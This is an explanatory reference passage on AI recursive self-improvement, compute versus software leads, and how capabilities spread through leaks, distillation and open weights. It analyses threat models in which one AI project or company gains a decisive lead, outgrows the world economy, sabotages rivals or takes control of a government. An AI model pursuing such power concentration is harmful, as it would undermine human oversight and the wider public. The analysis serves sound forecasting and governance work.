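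OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. So they would trade some compute for AI labour, at least at present levels. The survey can't show whether they would still make that trade if they had a thousand times as many agents and no more chips.

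An independent test had less impressive results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models a training setup that was already highly optimised and let each spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions.

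*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick low-hanging apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches saves a lot of work at first and then has nothing left to do. If AI agents are like this, a burst of fast progress would end unless newer models could find the harder improvements. A heavily optimised program is a hard test for agents because people have already made most of the easy improvements.

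### Whether the loop is strong enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines some of these figures into a rough test. On Epoch AI's capability index, a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must increase research effort enough to produce the next 2.7-fold gain. The paper assumes that returns to research are 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown about threefold a year. Each extra point on the index then has to increase research effort by at least 15%.

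The actual gain seems to have been smaller. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, or 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, they would have needed to become about ten times as productive. According to the paper, even the fourfold figure is too high, so on these numbers the loop was too weak to reach the threshold.

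But the result depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and the other inputs stay the same, returns are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. An average over 16 points also hides any recent increase, and the paper predicts that each new point will be worth more than earlier ones. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

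A more direct test is whether AI is improving faster. Anthropic has promised to take extra precautions once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point, and that it gave METR 11 weeks to investigate. METR reported in November that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its evidence included test scores for three models that Anthropic hadn't released.

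Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports METR's central estimate of the acceleration as 1.9 times, starting in October 2025. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times, just short of Anthropic's threshold. METR's best guess may therefore be consistent with what Anthropic said in August, but the uncertainty is large enough that Anthropic could already have crossed the threshold.

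METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the change but couldn't explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the argument for the 80%, so outsiders can't check it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) also points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, which came out shortly before the company's planned public share sale. METR's finding is still better evidence than the companies' own surveys, because METR saw the scores and looked for other explanations. But it needs confirmation from another company.

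Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has found no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks so far. We wouldn't necessarily expect to see any at this speed. AI labour speeds up research but doesn't directly add chips, so research has to speed up by more than a factor of 2 to double overall progress, as Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*. If compute and software used to contribute equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress would have to triple. That exceeds a ceiling of 2 but is well below the ceiling of 5.7 implied by Epoch AI's manufacturing figure.

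Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing throughout this period. Even if extra training chips didn't cause the acceleration, the AI researchers and their experiments needed chips too. The finding therefore shows that AI can speed up research while compute grows, but not whether the acceleration would continue if compute stopped growing.

In practice, better AI also brings in money that pays for more chips, which help to make AI better still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives each feedback loop of this kind a strength, and progress accelerates if the strengths add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself, but progress would accelerate if it were combined with a revenue loop of 0.4. That acceleration would depend on how quickly factories could make the chips, so it would start more slowly than one driven by software alone.

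## How compute and algorithms set the size of a lead

Several companies are running these feedback loops at once, and some started ahead of others. A developer can be ahead because it has more chips, because it knows methods that its rivals don't, or both.

### A simple model

The following model is this reference's own illustration. It adds the two advantages together, in orders of magnitude of effective compute:

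gap = log<sub>10</sub>(compute ratio) + software growth × leak time

The compute ratio is the leader's training compute divided by the follower's. *Leak time* is the delay between the leader's use of a software improvement and the follower's use of it, or of an equivalent that the follower found for itself. At any moment, the follower lacks whatever the leader discovered during the last leak time. To express the gap as time, divide it by the speed at which the follower is moving:

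lead in years = gap ÷ (compute growth + software growth)

Both growth rates are in OOMs a year. The model assumes that these rates and the leak time stay constant. It also assumes that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's and that each improvement works equally well for both.

Suppose the leader has five times the follower's compute, a gap of 0.70 orders of magnitude (OOM), and both increase their compute fivefold a year. The leader's software improves threefold a year (0.48 OOM), and each improvement leaks to the follower after four months. Software gains 0.16 OOM in four months, so the total gap in effective compute is 0.86 OOM. Effective compute grows by 1.18 OOM a year (0.70 from compute and 0.48 from software), so the follower is about nine months behind.

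A fast case needs a higher rate of software growth. In Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner puts the trend in algorithmic efficiency at about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and argues that automated researchers could fit a decade of that progress, or 5 orders of magnitude, into one year. His estimate already allows for a shortage of compute, since he expects a millionfold increase in research effort to make progress only about ten times as fast.

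| Software growth | Leak time | Gap | Compute's share of the gap | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 OOM a year | 4 months | 0.86 OOM (7 times) | 81% | 9 months |
| 5 OOMs a year | 4 months | 2.4 OOMs (230 times) | 30% | 5 months |
| 5 OOMs a year | 1 week | 0.8 OOM (6 times) | 88% | 7 weeks |

Faster software makes the leader's advantage in effective compute about 30 times as large, but it also cuts the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position from nine months to five. If methods leak within a week, secrecy gives the leader very little advantage, and most of the remaining lead comes from having more chips.

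When growth is faster, the lead is shorter in months because more of the growth comes from software, where the follower catches up sooner than in compute. The follower will match the leader's present compute in 12 months and present software in four. The lead is the average of these two delays, weighted by each input's share of growth. At the slower rate, compute provides 59% of growth and the lead is nine months. At 5 OOMs a year, compute provides only 12%, so the lead falls to five months, slightly longer than the four months software takes to leak.

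So faster software doesn't always shorten a lead. If the leader could keep its methods secret for two years, its lead would be 17 months at the slower rate and more than 22 at the faster one.

### Chips against secrets

A developer with the best methods but fewer chips than its rival is ahead overall only if software progress during one leak time outweighs the rival's advantage in chips. The table shows how long the developer has to keep its improvements secret to match its rival.

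| Rival's advantage in compute | Software grows 0.48 OOM a year | Software grows 5 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 3 weeks |
| 5 times | 17 months | 7 weeks |
| 10 times | 25 months | 10 weeks |
| 100 times | 50 months | 21 weeks |

Situational Awareness predicts that within a few years, algorithmic breakthroughs will matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times as large. If software kept improving at its recent pace, a company would have to keep its methods secret for two to four years to gain an advantage that large. If software improved by 5 OOMs a year, 10 to 21 weeks would be enough.

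The prediction could also come true without an explosion. The model treats software progress as steady, but Aschenbrenner is thinking mainly of a few large ideas that could take AI beyond today's language models. A single idea worth 2 OOMs would make up for a rival's cluster being up to 100 times larger, from the day a lab first used the idea until it leaked.

The formula understates the value of chips in one respect, because some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. In the earlier example of a method with an exponent a quarter larger, a leader with five times the follower's compute would save about 1.5 times as much. That adds almost 0.2 OOM to the gap, which would remain even if the method leaked to the follower.

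It overstates their value in another respect, because a developer can choose how to use its chips. If a leader puts only a tenth of its compute into final training runs, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024, a follower with a fifth of the leader's chips could match those runs with half of its own. The follower would then have a ninth as much compute as the leader for everything else, including experiments, but it needs few experiments if it learns the leader's results within weeks. A follower that relies on leaks can therefore train a model as large as the leader's, though it could not run as many copies.

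### When a lead compounds

The assumption of constant growth is the hardest to defend, because better AI can speed up its developer's research. In an example from the previous section, the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months, and each later doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. Suppose two developers with the same number of chips follow this path four months apart.

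| Months since the leader began | Leader's advantage in efficiency |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 times |
| 12 | 4 times |
| 20 | 13 times |
| 24 | 97 times |

The follower is still four months behind, but four months of progress now adds far more capability. If this continued, a leader would give up a rapidly growing part of its capability advantage each time it spent a month on safety tests.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies similar mathematics to whole economies. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, one that is eight times as large stays eight times as large. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Its growth rate then rises with its size:

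*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

Here *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the country's output at the start and *k* is a constant. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1, and *k* is 0.05 a year. The larger economy is twice the size of the smaller at first, three times after five years and 11 times after nine. The smaller one stays exactly ten years behind. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much, so the formula describes what would happen if they are wrong.

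For a lead to get longer in time as well, the leader has to advance faster than the follower will when it reaches the same level. More chips make this possible, because a developer with a fifth of the hardware can run only a fifth as many automated researchers at any given level of software. If both developers start with the same software, and five times the researchers make progress only √5 times as fast because some duplicate one another's work, the leader would complete ten doublings in 19 months and the follower in 42, a lead of almost two years.

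But this holds only if the follower has to discover everything for itself. If the leader's methods reach the follower after four months, the follower can't fall more than four months behind in software, however slow its own research is. Leaks therefore limit how far a software lead can compound, and they matter most to followers with few chips.

### Who gains from each kind of explosion

Forethought expects an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power among those who already own the chips and algorithms, possibly a single company. They would need nothing from anyone else, because the explosion would be over before new factories could matter. Forethought thinks this would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI compute and leading developers are.

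Slower explosions depend on more people. If progress also requires better chips, the companies that design chips, make them and build chipmaking machines could slow it by withholding their work, which gives them indirect power. If it requires many more chips, mining, construction and energy become important as well. Forethought thinks that China and the Gulf states would have better prospects in that case, because they can expand industry quickly and regulate it lightly. Authoritarian governments in general might have an advantage over democracies. Power would be spread most widely in this case, but not necessarily among the people one would want to have it.

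Forethought's view of software explosions conflicts with the idea that software leads pass from one competitor to another. Which view is right depends on how much software improves during one leak time.

Suppose an explosion improves software by 6 OOMs in six months. If methods take four months to leak, the follower is 4 OOMs behind in software, and no likely advantage in chips could make up for that, so the company that starts with the best algorithms wins. If methods leak in a week, the follower is only 0.23 OOM behind, which is less than a company gains from having twice as many chips. The company with the most hardware then wins, even if a rival makes every important discovery.

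Power ends up concentrated in both cases, but different actors hold it. Forethought's phrase "owners of AI chips and algorithms" doesn't specify which, because Forethought mostly considers a front-runner that has both. The lead passes from one developer to another only when methods leak quickly and the leading developers have roughly equal numbers of chips. The software term is then small and the compute term is close to zero, so a modest discovery is enough to put a different company in front.

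A software lead also disappears once software stops improving. In the second row of the first table, the leader is 2.4 OOMs ahead. If software progress suddenly stopped at that point, the leader's last improvements would leak to the follower within four months, and the gap would fall to the 0.70 OOM that comes from chips. The leader would lose most of its advantage in capability but have a longer lead in time, because with only compute still growing, the follower would need 12 months to close the remaining gap, compared with five months for the 2.4 OOM gap during the explosion.

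### Turning a temporary lead into a lasting one

A leader that expects its methods to leak has reason to use them to gain an advantage that can't leak. In Forethought's example, a company automates AI research before anyone else and gets a burst of algorithmic progress. It then buys most of the world's AI compute, either because its superior demonstrations attract investors or because it can earn more from each chip than its rivals. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage other developers.

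In the simple model, a leader that raised its compute ratio from 5 to 20 in this way would be 1.3 OOMs ahead even after all its methods had leaked. At the usual growth of compute, that is a lead of 22 months instead of 12. The company has to buy the chips while its software lead lasts, so leak time also determines how long it has to do this. During a shortage, there may be few chips for sale.

Forethought extends the example by asking whether one company could then outgrow the world economy. The company would need more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined, and the world has about $400 trillion of it. Starting from $1 trillion, the company would have to double its stock nine times, or once a month if it has nine months before a rival catches up. Forethought originally estimated that the stock would double about once a year after human-level AI arrives,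 so it thought the company probably wouldn't succeed. It later added that faster doubling is more plausible if a software explosion comes first.

A country would have an easier time, but it faces two obstacles, the first of which is trade. If a country with a quarter of world output tried to grow on its own, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To prevent this, it would need more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share through AI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

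The other obstacle is copying, which Forethought considers the strongest objection to its argument. Followers can use the results of the leader's research without doing the difficult work themselves. Keeping those results from them would take a large, coordinated effort, because the leading country's own companies would want to sell abroad. German factories and workers, for example, would be worth far more with advice from American AI, so American AI companies would compete to provide it. The factories would then make advanced robots, which would build the next generation of robots in Germany too. If most of the world's workers and machines are outside the leading country, the most profitable way to use its AI is to sell it abroad, which also gives other countries what the AI helps produce.

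### A decisive lead in a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo thought in 2019 that a slow takeoff could still lead to extreme concentration of power, even though rivals would have years to respond. He assumed, following Christiano, that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and on that assumption put the chance that a single AI project could take over the world at more than 30%.

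Kokotajlo argued that such a project wouldn't have to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, as the usual objection assumes, because its rivals also keep secrets from one another. Every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. Suppose the leader has 100 secrets and each of 50 rivals has 20. The rivals have 1,000 secrets in total, but each can use only its own 20, so the leader is ahead of every one of them. A coalition could pool its secrets, but he thought this would be harder for AI companies than trade agreements are for countries, because so much of the knowledge passes between a few talented people in person.

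To judge how large a lead would be enough, he looked at military history. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that on several occasions in the past 300 years one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, those 30 years would shrink to between three years and about four months, so a lead of that length should be enough.

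He thought an AI project could keep secrets for that long. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. One company is also easier to seal off than a whole economy like Britain's, which failed to keep its early industrial technology at home. And a company would not have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors had financed unprofitable AI research for years.

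In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and the front-runner's one-year lead shrinks to six months. He compared that six-month lead to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. On his assumptions, the range should be 5 to 50 years, so a six-month lead would meet his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

He later withdrew the argument because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as described earlier. In his corrected example, 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, so only a tenth of the software growth is secret. Using that share in the simple model's fast case, with a four-month leak time, cuts the gap from 2.4 to 0.87 OOM and the lead from five months to eight weeks. Most of what remains comes from chips, which Kokotajlo's model of projects and ideas doesn't include.

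Even after the correction, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argues that leads of four months to three years are fairly common in technology and that such a lead would probably be decisive. It also suggests that it might be enough for one company to do 30% of the strategically important research. If the company kept all of that research secret, the gap would be 1.2 OOMs and the lead 11 weeks. The review considers a company more likely to gain control of the US government through AI-aided lobbying and activism than through war, partly because this might take a much smaller advantage.

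A reader of the review asked whether the ability to take over the world depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that a model built that way would probably be better. If the reader is right, the withdrawn argument regains some force, because fast progress widens the gap in capability even as it shortens the lead in time. But nobody knows how wide the gap would have to be. A gap of 1.2 OOMs is less than half the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 by Forethought's conversion. That doesn't sound like enough for a takeover, though a small difference between two superhuman systems might matter more.

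### How often the top model changes

Released models provide some evidence of how long leads last. Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on its capability index from March 2023 to June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders, whose median time at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it came out, and that competition has since become much fiercer, with smaller and more frequent improvements.

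These figures overstate how often the lead passes from one company to another, because they also count a company replacing its own leading model. OpenAI's o1, for example, replaced its o1-mini. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro led for 58 days before GPT-5 replaced it, and GPT-5 led for 61 days before GPT-5 Pro replaced it. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI then stayed first until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so it led for more than five months with three models.

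Some of the changes at the top are also too small to be meaningful, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by half a point, while the uncertainty range for GPT-5 alone covers nine points. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 points to 160. In the later table behind Epoch AI's record, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points, so Anthropic never led. Epoch AI says that counting only statistically significant changes would make several of the leads moderately longer.

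Release dates can change which company has the top model even when no company's underlying position changes. If two companies are exactly level and each releases a model every 14 weeks, with the second company's releases halfway between the first's, the top model changes every seven weeks, though neither company is ever ahead in its laboratory. The same would happen if the second company were always three weeks behind, because each of its new models would still beat a rival model that was seven weeks old.

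The index also misses models that a company keeps to itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find software vulnerabilities before the model's public release. Epoch AI's table lists an early version of that model but gives it no score. If a leading company stopped publishing, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, the index could show close competition while the real lead grew.

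Still, when a rival's model ends another model's time at the top, that time is an upper limit on how long the rival took to reach the same level with a released model. Since GPT-4, rivals have been able to match every company's models within a few months of release. One would expect this if the leading companies had similar amounts of compute and their methods leaked fairly quickly. With equal compute, a four-month leak time and the slower rate of software growth, the simple model gives a lead of seven weeks. The exact match with Epoch AI's median is a coincidence, because time at the top also depends on release dates. But a fivefold difference in compute would have given a lead of nine months.

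The record covers a period when progress was much slower than in the fast case. A seven-week lead gives the leader about 1.4 times the effective compute at a total of 1.18 OOMs a year, but would give it almost six times at 5.7 OOMs a year.

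## How capabilities spread to followers

The companies that alternate in the lead all have very large computing budgets. Everyone else has to wait until a capability becomes cheap enough to train, or until somebody publishes or steals a finished model. The length of the wait depends on what they have to copy. Unlike chips, ideas and trained models are information, so anyone who has one copy can make many more.

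### Falling costs and better models

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, found that making AI cheaper by reducing the data it needs only partly helps small companies catch up with large ones. The improvement has an *access effect*, because more people can reach a given level of performance. It also has a *performance effect*, because a given amount of data yields a better model, including for those who already had the most data.

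Pilz and colleagues applied the same reasoning to money spent on compute:

performance = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(investment))

Here *f*<sub>h</sub> converts dollars into computing operations, and *f*<sub>a</sub> converts operations into performance. Better chips raise *f*<sub>h</sub> and better algorithms raise *f*<sub>a</sub>. Either improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given capability and increases the performance that a given budget can buy.

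Their example has three actors: a large investor in compute, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. To put numbers on it, suppose that capability X would cost $400 million to train today and that the cost falls fourfold a year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a similar rate, with hardware improving 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold.

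| Actor | Training budget | Can train X after |
|---|---|---|
| Large investor | $100 million | 1 year |
| Smaller company | $1 million | 4.3 years |
| Individual | $1,000 | 9.3 years |

By the time the individual can train X, the large investor's $100 million buys 100,000 times the effective compute that X requires. Anyone with $1,000 can now have the capability, but the investor is as far ahead of the individual in effective compute as at the start.

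The gap stays constant only because the example holds budgets fixed and gives everyone the same improvements. In practice, the largest budgets have grown. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. But OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, so its spending may have risen more than 20-fold while the cost of matching GPT-3 fell.

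Keeping algorithms secret also widens the gap. If followers benefited only from better hardware, the smaller company in the example would get X almost 17 years after the large investor instead of just over three. This is an extreme case, since followers make discoveries too.

A performance ceiling has the opposite effect. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so even unlimited compute would bring little further improvement. The leader stops advancing at the ceiling, and the others catch up. A small advantage can still be valuable. A trading firm can profit from being slightly faster than its rivals, and Tucker and colleagues point out that a large company often earns more from the same improvement because it has more customers.

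### Whether diminishing returns close the gap

Even without a ceiling, each further reduction in a model's error takes more compute than the last. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this will eventually bring developers with small budgets (the "meek") close to the leaders. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. Both get the same improvements in chips and algorithms. The error in predicting text, called the *loss*, is

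loss = 1,070 × *C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

where *C* is effective compute and 1.7 is the error that no amount of training can remove. With their growth rates, the formula gives these results:

| Years since the start | Leader's advantage in compute | Difference in loss | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3 | 45 times | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
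| 15 | 200 million times | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

The difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, although the leader's advantage in compute keeps growing. The delay before the follower matches the leader's loss grows throughout, because the follower moves along the same path at about half the speed. After 15 years, the leader would be spending about $200 billion on a training run to keep its loss 0.03 lower than the follower's. Whether the follower has nearly caught up depends on how much that difference matters.

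An advantage in compute may help very little on tests with a maximum score. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the top score on MMLU-Pro. But when they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap between small and large models seemed to stay constant or grow. They call the evidence inconclusive.

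They also concede that their formula measures how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text. Developers increasingly train models by trial and error, and on data that other models generate. So a leader may be learning skills that a follower would never learn by getting better at predicting that text.

In July 2026, some of the same researchers showed in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that two models can converge on one measure but not on another. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.9%, and a single mistake ruins the task. They differ by less than one percentage point per step, but the weaker model has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task and the stronger one a 693-step task. If both error rates then fall a hundredfold, the per-step gap shrinks to less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but the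 task lengths grow to about 6,900 and 69,000 steps.

They show mathematically that developers' scores on any measure with an upper limit converge in the long run, even if one developer's compute grows exponentially faster. On a measure without a limit, scores converge, under mild conditions, only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Epoch AI's capability scale rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, which is too fast for convergence, so a developer whose compute keeps growing faster than its rivals' would keep pulling ahead on that scale.

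The best chess programs can keep improving against one another, but any budget smartphone can already beat the world champion. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some dangerous capabilities are like beating the champion, because most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a fixed threshold, such as reliably helping a user reproduce a software vulnerability. Secrecy would delay small developers, but they would eventually pass the threshold too if some progress is shared. In a contest between attackers and defenders, however, the better-funded model might keep its advantage indefinitely.

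### What each channel carries

So far, the followers have trained their own models. They can also copy part or all of someone else's work.

| Channel | What the follower gets | Compute the follower still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publication, staff moves or rediscovery | A method | For experiments, training and running the model |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers | For running the model and a smaller amount of training |
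| Open or stolen weights | The finished model | For running the model |
| Paid access | Use of a model on its owner's chips | None, as long as the owner allows it |

Publication has become a less important way for capabilities to spread. In 2019, OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms, but its 2023 paper on GPT-4 contained almost none of this information. Pilz and colleagues conclude that improvements at the leading companies now spread mainly when employees change jobs or rivals make the same discoveries.

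Followers can rediscover capabilities quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, its first reasoning model, several other laboratories had their own.

A follower who learns a method only from the finished product can't have a very short leak time. The leader trains and tests its model before anyone else sees it, and the follower then needs perhaps three months for its own training run. An employee who changes jobs halfway through the leader's training run could shorten this delay considerably. The one-week leak time assumed in an earlier example would require something like a constant flow of inside information.

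Developers still need to run experiments even when they know what a rival did. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Leaders also learn from followers, since leaders can read academic papers and study open models as easily as anyone else.

A follower gains much more from obtaining a model's weights than from learning a method. If each parameter takes one byte, a trillion-parameter model fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Anyone who has that file has the result of the whole training run without paying for it. The weights don't include the training data or the recipe, so a thief can run and adapt the model but may not know how to train a better one.

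Followers get open weights only when a developer chooses to publish them, and developers can change their policies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta had reportedly planned to keep its next generation of models closed, and then reportedly planned to release open versions "eventually". Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models in 2025. A follower that depends on open weights can therefore lose access to new ones without any change in technology.

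### Learning from a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Several companies complained in 2026 that rivals were distilling their models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. Google has made similar complaints. In one case, someone allegedly sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to learn how it reasons, according to Fast Company Middle East. The companies have a commercial interest in making these accusations, and the accusations don't establish how much any copying helped.

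Distillation could have helped followers a lot. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil a reasoning model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. If each of the 100,000 prompts to Gemini had produced 10,000 tokens, the total would have been 1 billion, a quarter of the 4 billion in Epoch's estimate.

The quality of a distilled copy depends on its size. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, the copy scored 94% on a mathematics test and 62% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with R1's 97% and 72%. A copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. A follower that needs only one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a good general model.

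Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed for general ability several-fold. If the saving is threefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can do about as well as it would with a third and no distillation, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Distillation also can't replace all of the trial-and-error training that reasoning models need, so the follower still has to build the systems for that training.

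The leader can limit distillation by keeping its best model private or offering it only to selected customers. Followers can also copy only the answers a public model gives, and developers train many models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, a Moonshot model, well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, though ahead of the previous best open model. The article names distillation as a possible explanation, and these refusals might be part of the reason.

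### How far behind open models are

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones measures diffusion fairly directly, because anyone with enough hardware can use an open-weight model once it is published. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open models since January had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Its October 2025 figure was three months.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the hacking ability of open and closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Zhipu AI's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks. On one attack, which took 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours,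 GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had fewer of these network tests and considers them weaker evidence.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer figures, one for hacking and one for checking furniture assembly from photographs.

| Ability | Source | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
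| Hacking | AISI | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These lags are much shorter than the first ones. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it took more than a year for an open model, Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. But the figures don't show a steady decline, and the rows are hard to compare because they use different tests.

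These estimates all measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. Epoch AI's scores show the difference. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had been the first closed model to exceed that score, five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Kimi K2.6 had improved on Moonshot's previous model, released 12 weeks earlier, by 3.4 points. At that pace, Moonshot would need more than six months to reach 159.4. The scores are uncertain by several points, so this is only an illustration.

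The difference could be larger in hacking, where AISI saw some of its biggest jumps ever in April 2026, from the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 came out in June but matched models from before those jumps, so its lag of four to seven months can't show how soon an open model will match Mythos. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

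Public tests may also make followers look more capable than they are, because followers can train on similar questions. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months would really be seven or eight. It also warns that some private tests may be unfair to open models, because the outside companies that run the models for the testers can make them perform worse.

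Open models also appear to be useful for more than passing tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly, whereas hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that open models will stay close behind in coding but remain in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible.

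Among released models, followers therefore seem to lag the leaders by roughly four to eight months. This estimate excludes any models the leaders have not released.

### Whether good ideas stay in one place

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated how ideas spread on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might make a few deep discoveries, use them to improve its AI, and outpace the rest of the world before anyone could copy it. Hanson answered that progress usually comes from many small innovations by many people, who copy and trade with one another, so the field should advance more or less together.

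Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether one AI could use what another had learned. Yudkowsky doubted that knowledge would move easily between systems with different designs. Hanson expected developers whose systems could share knowledge to do better than others.

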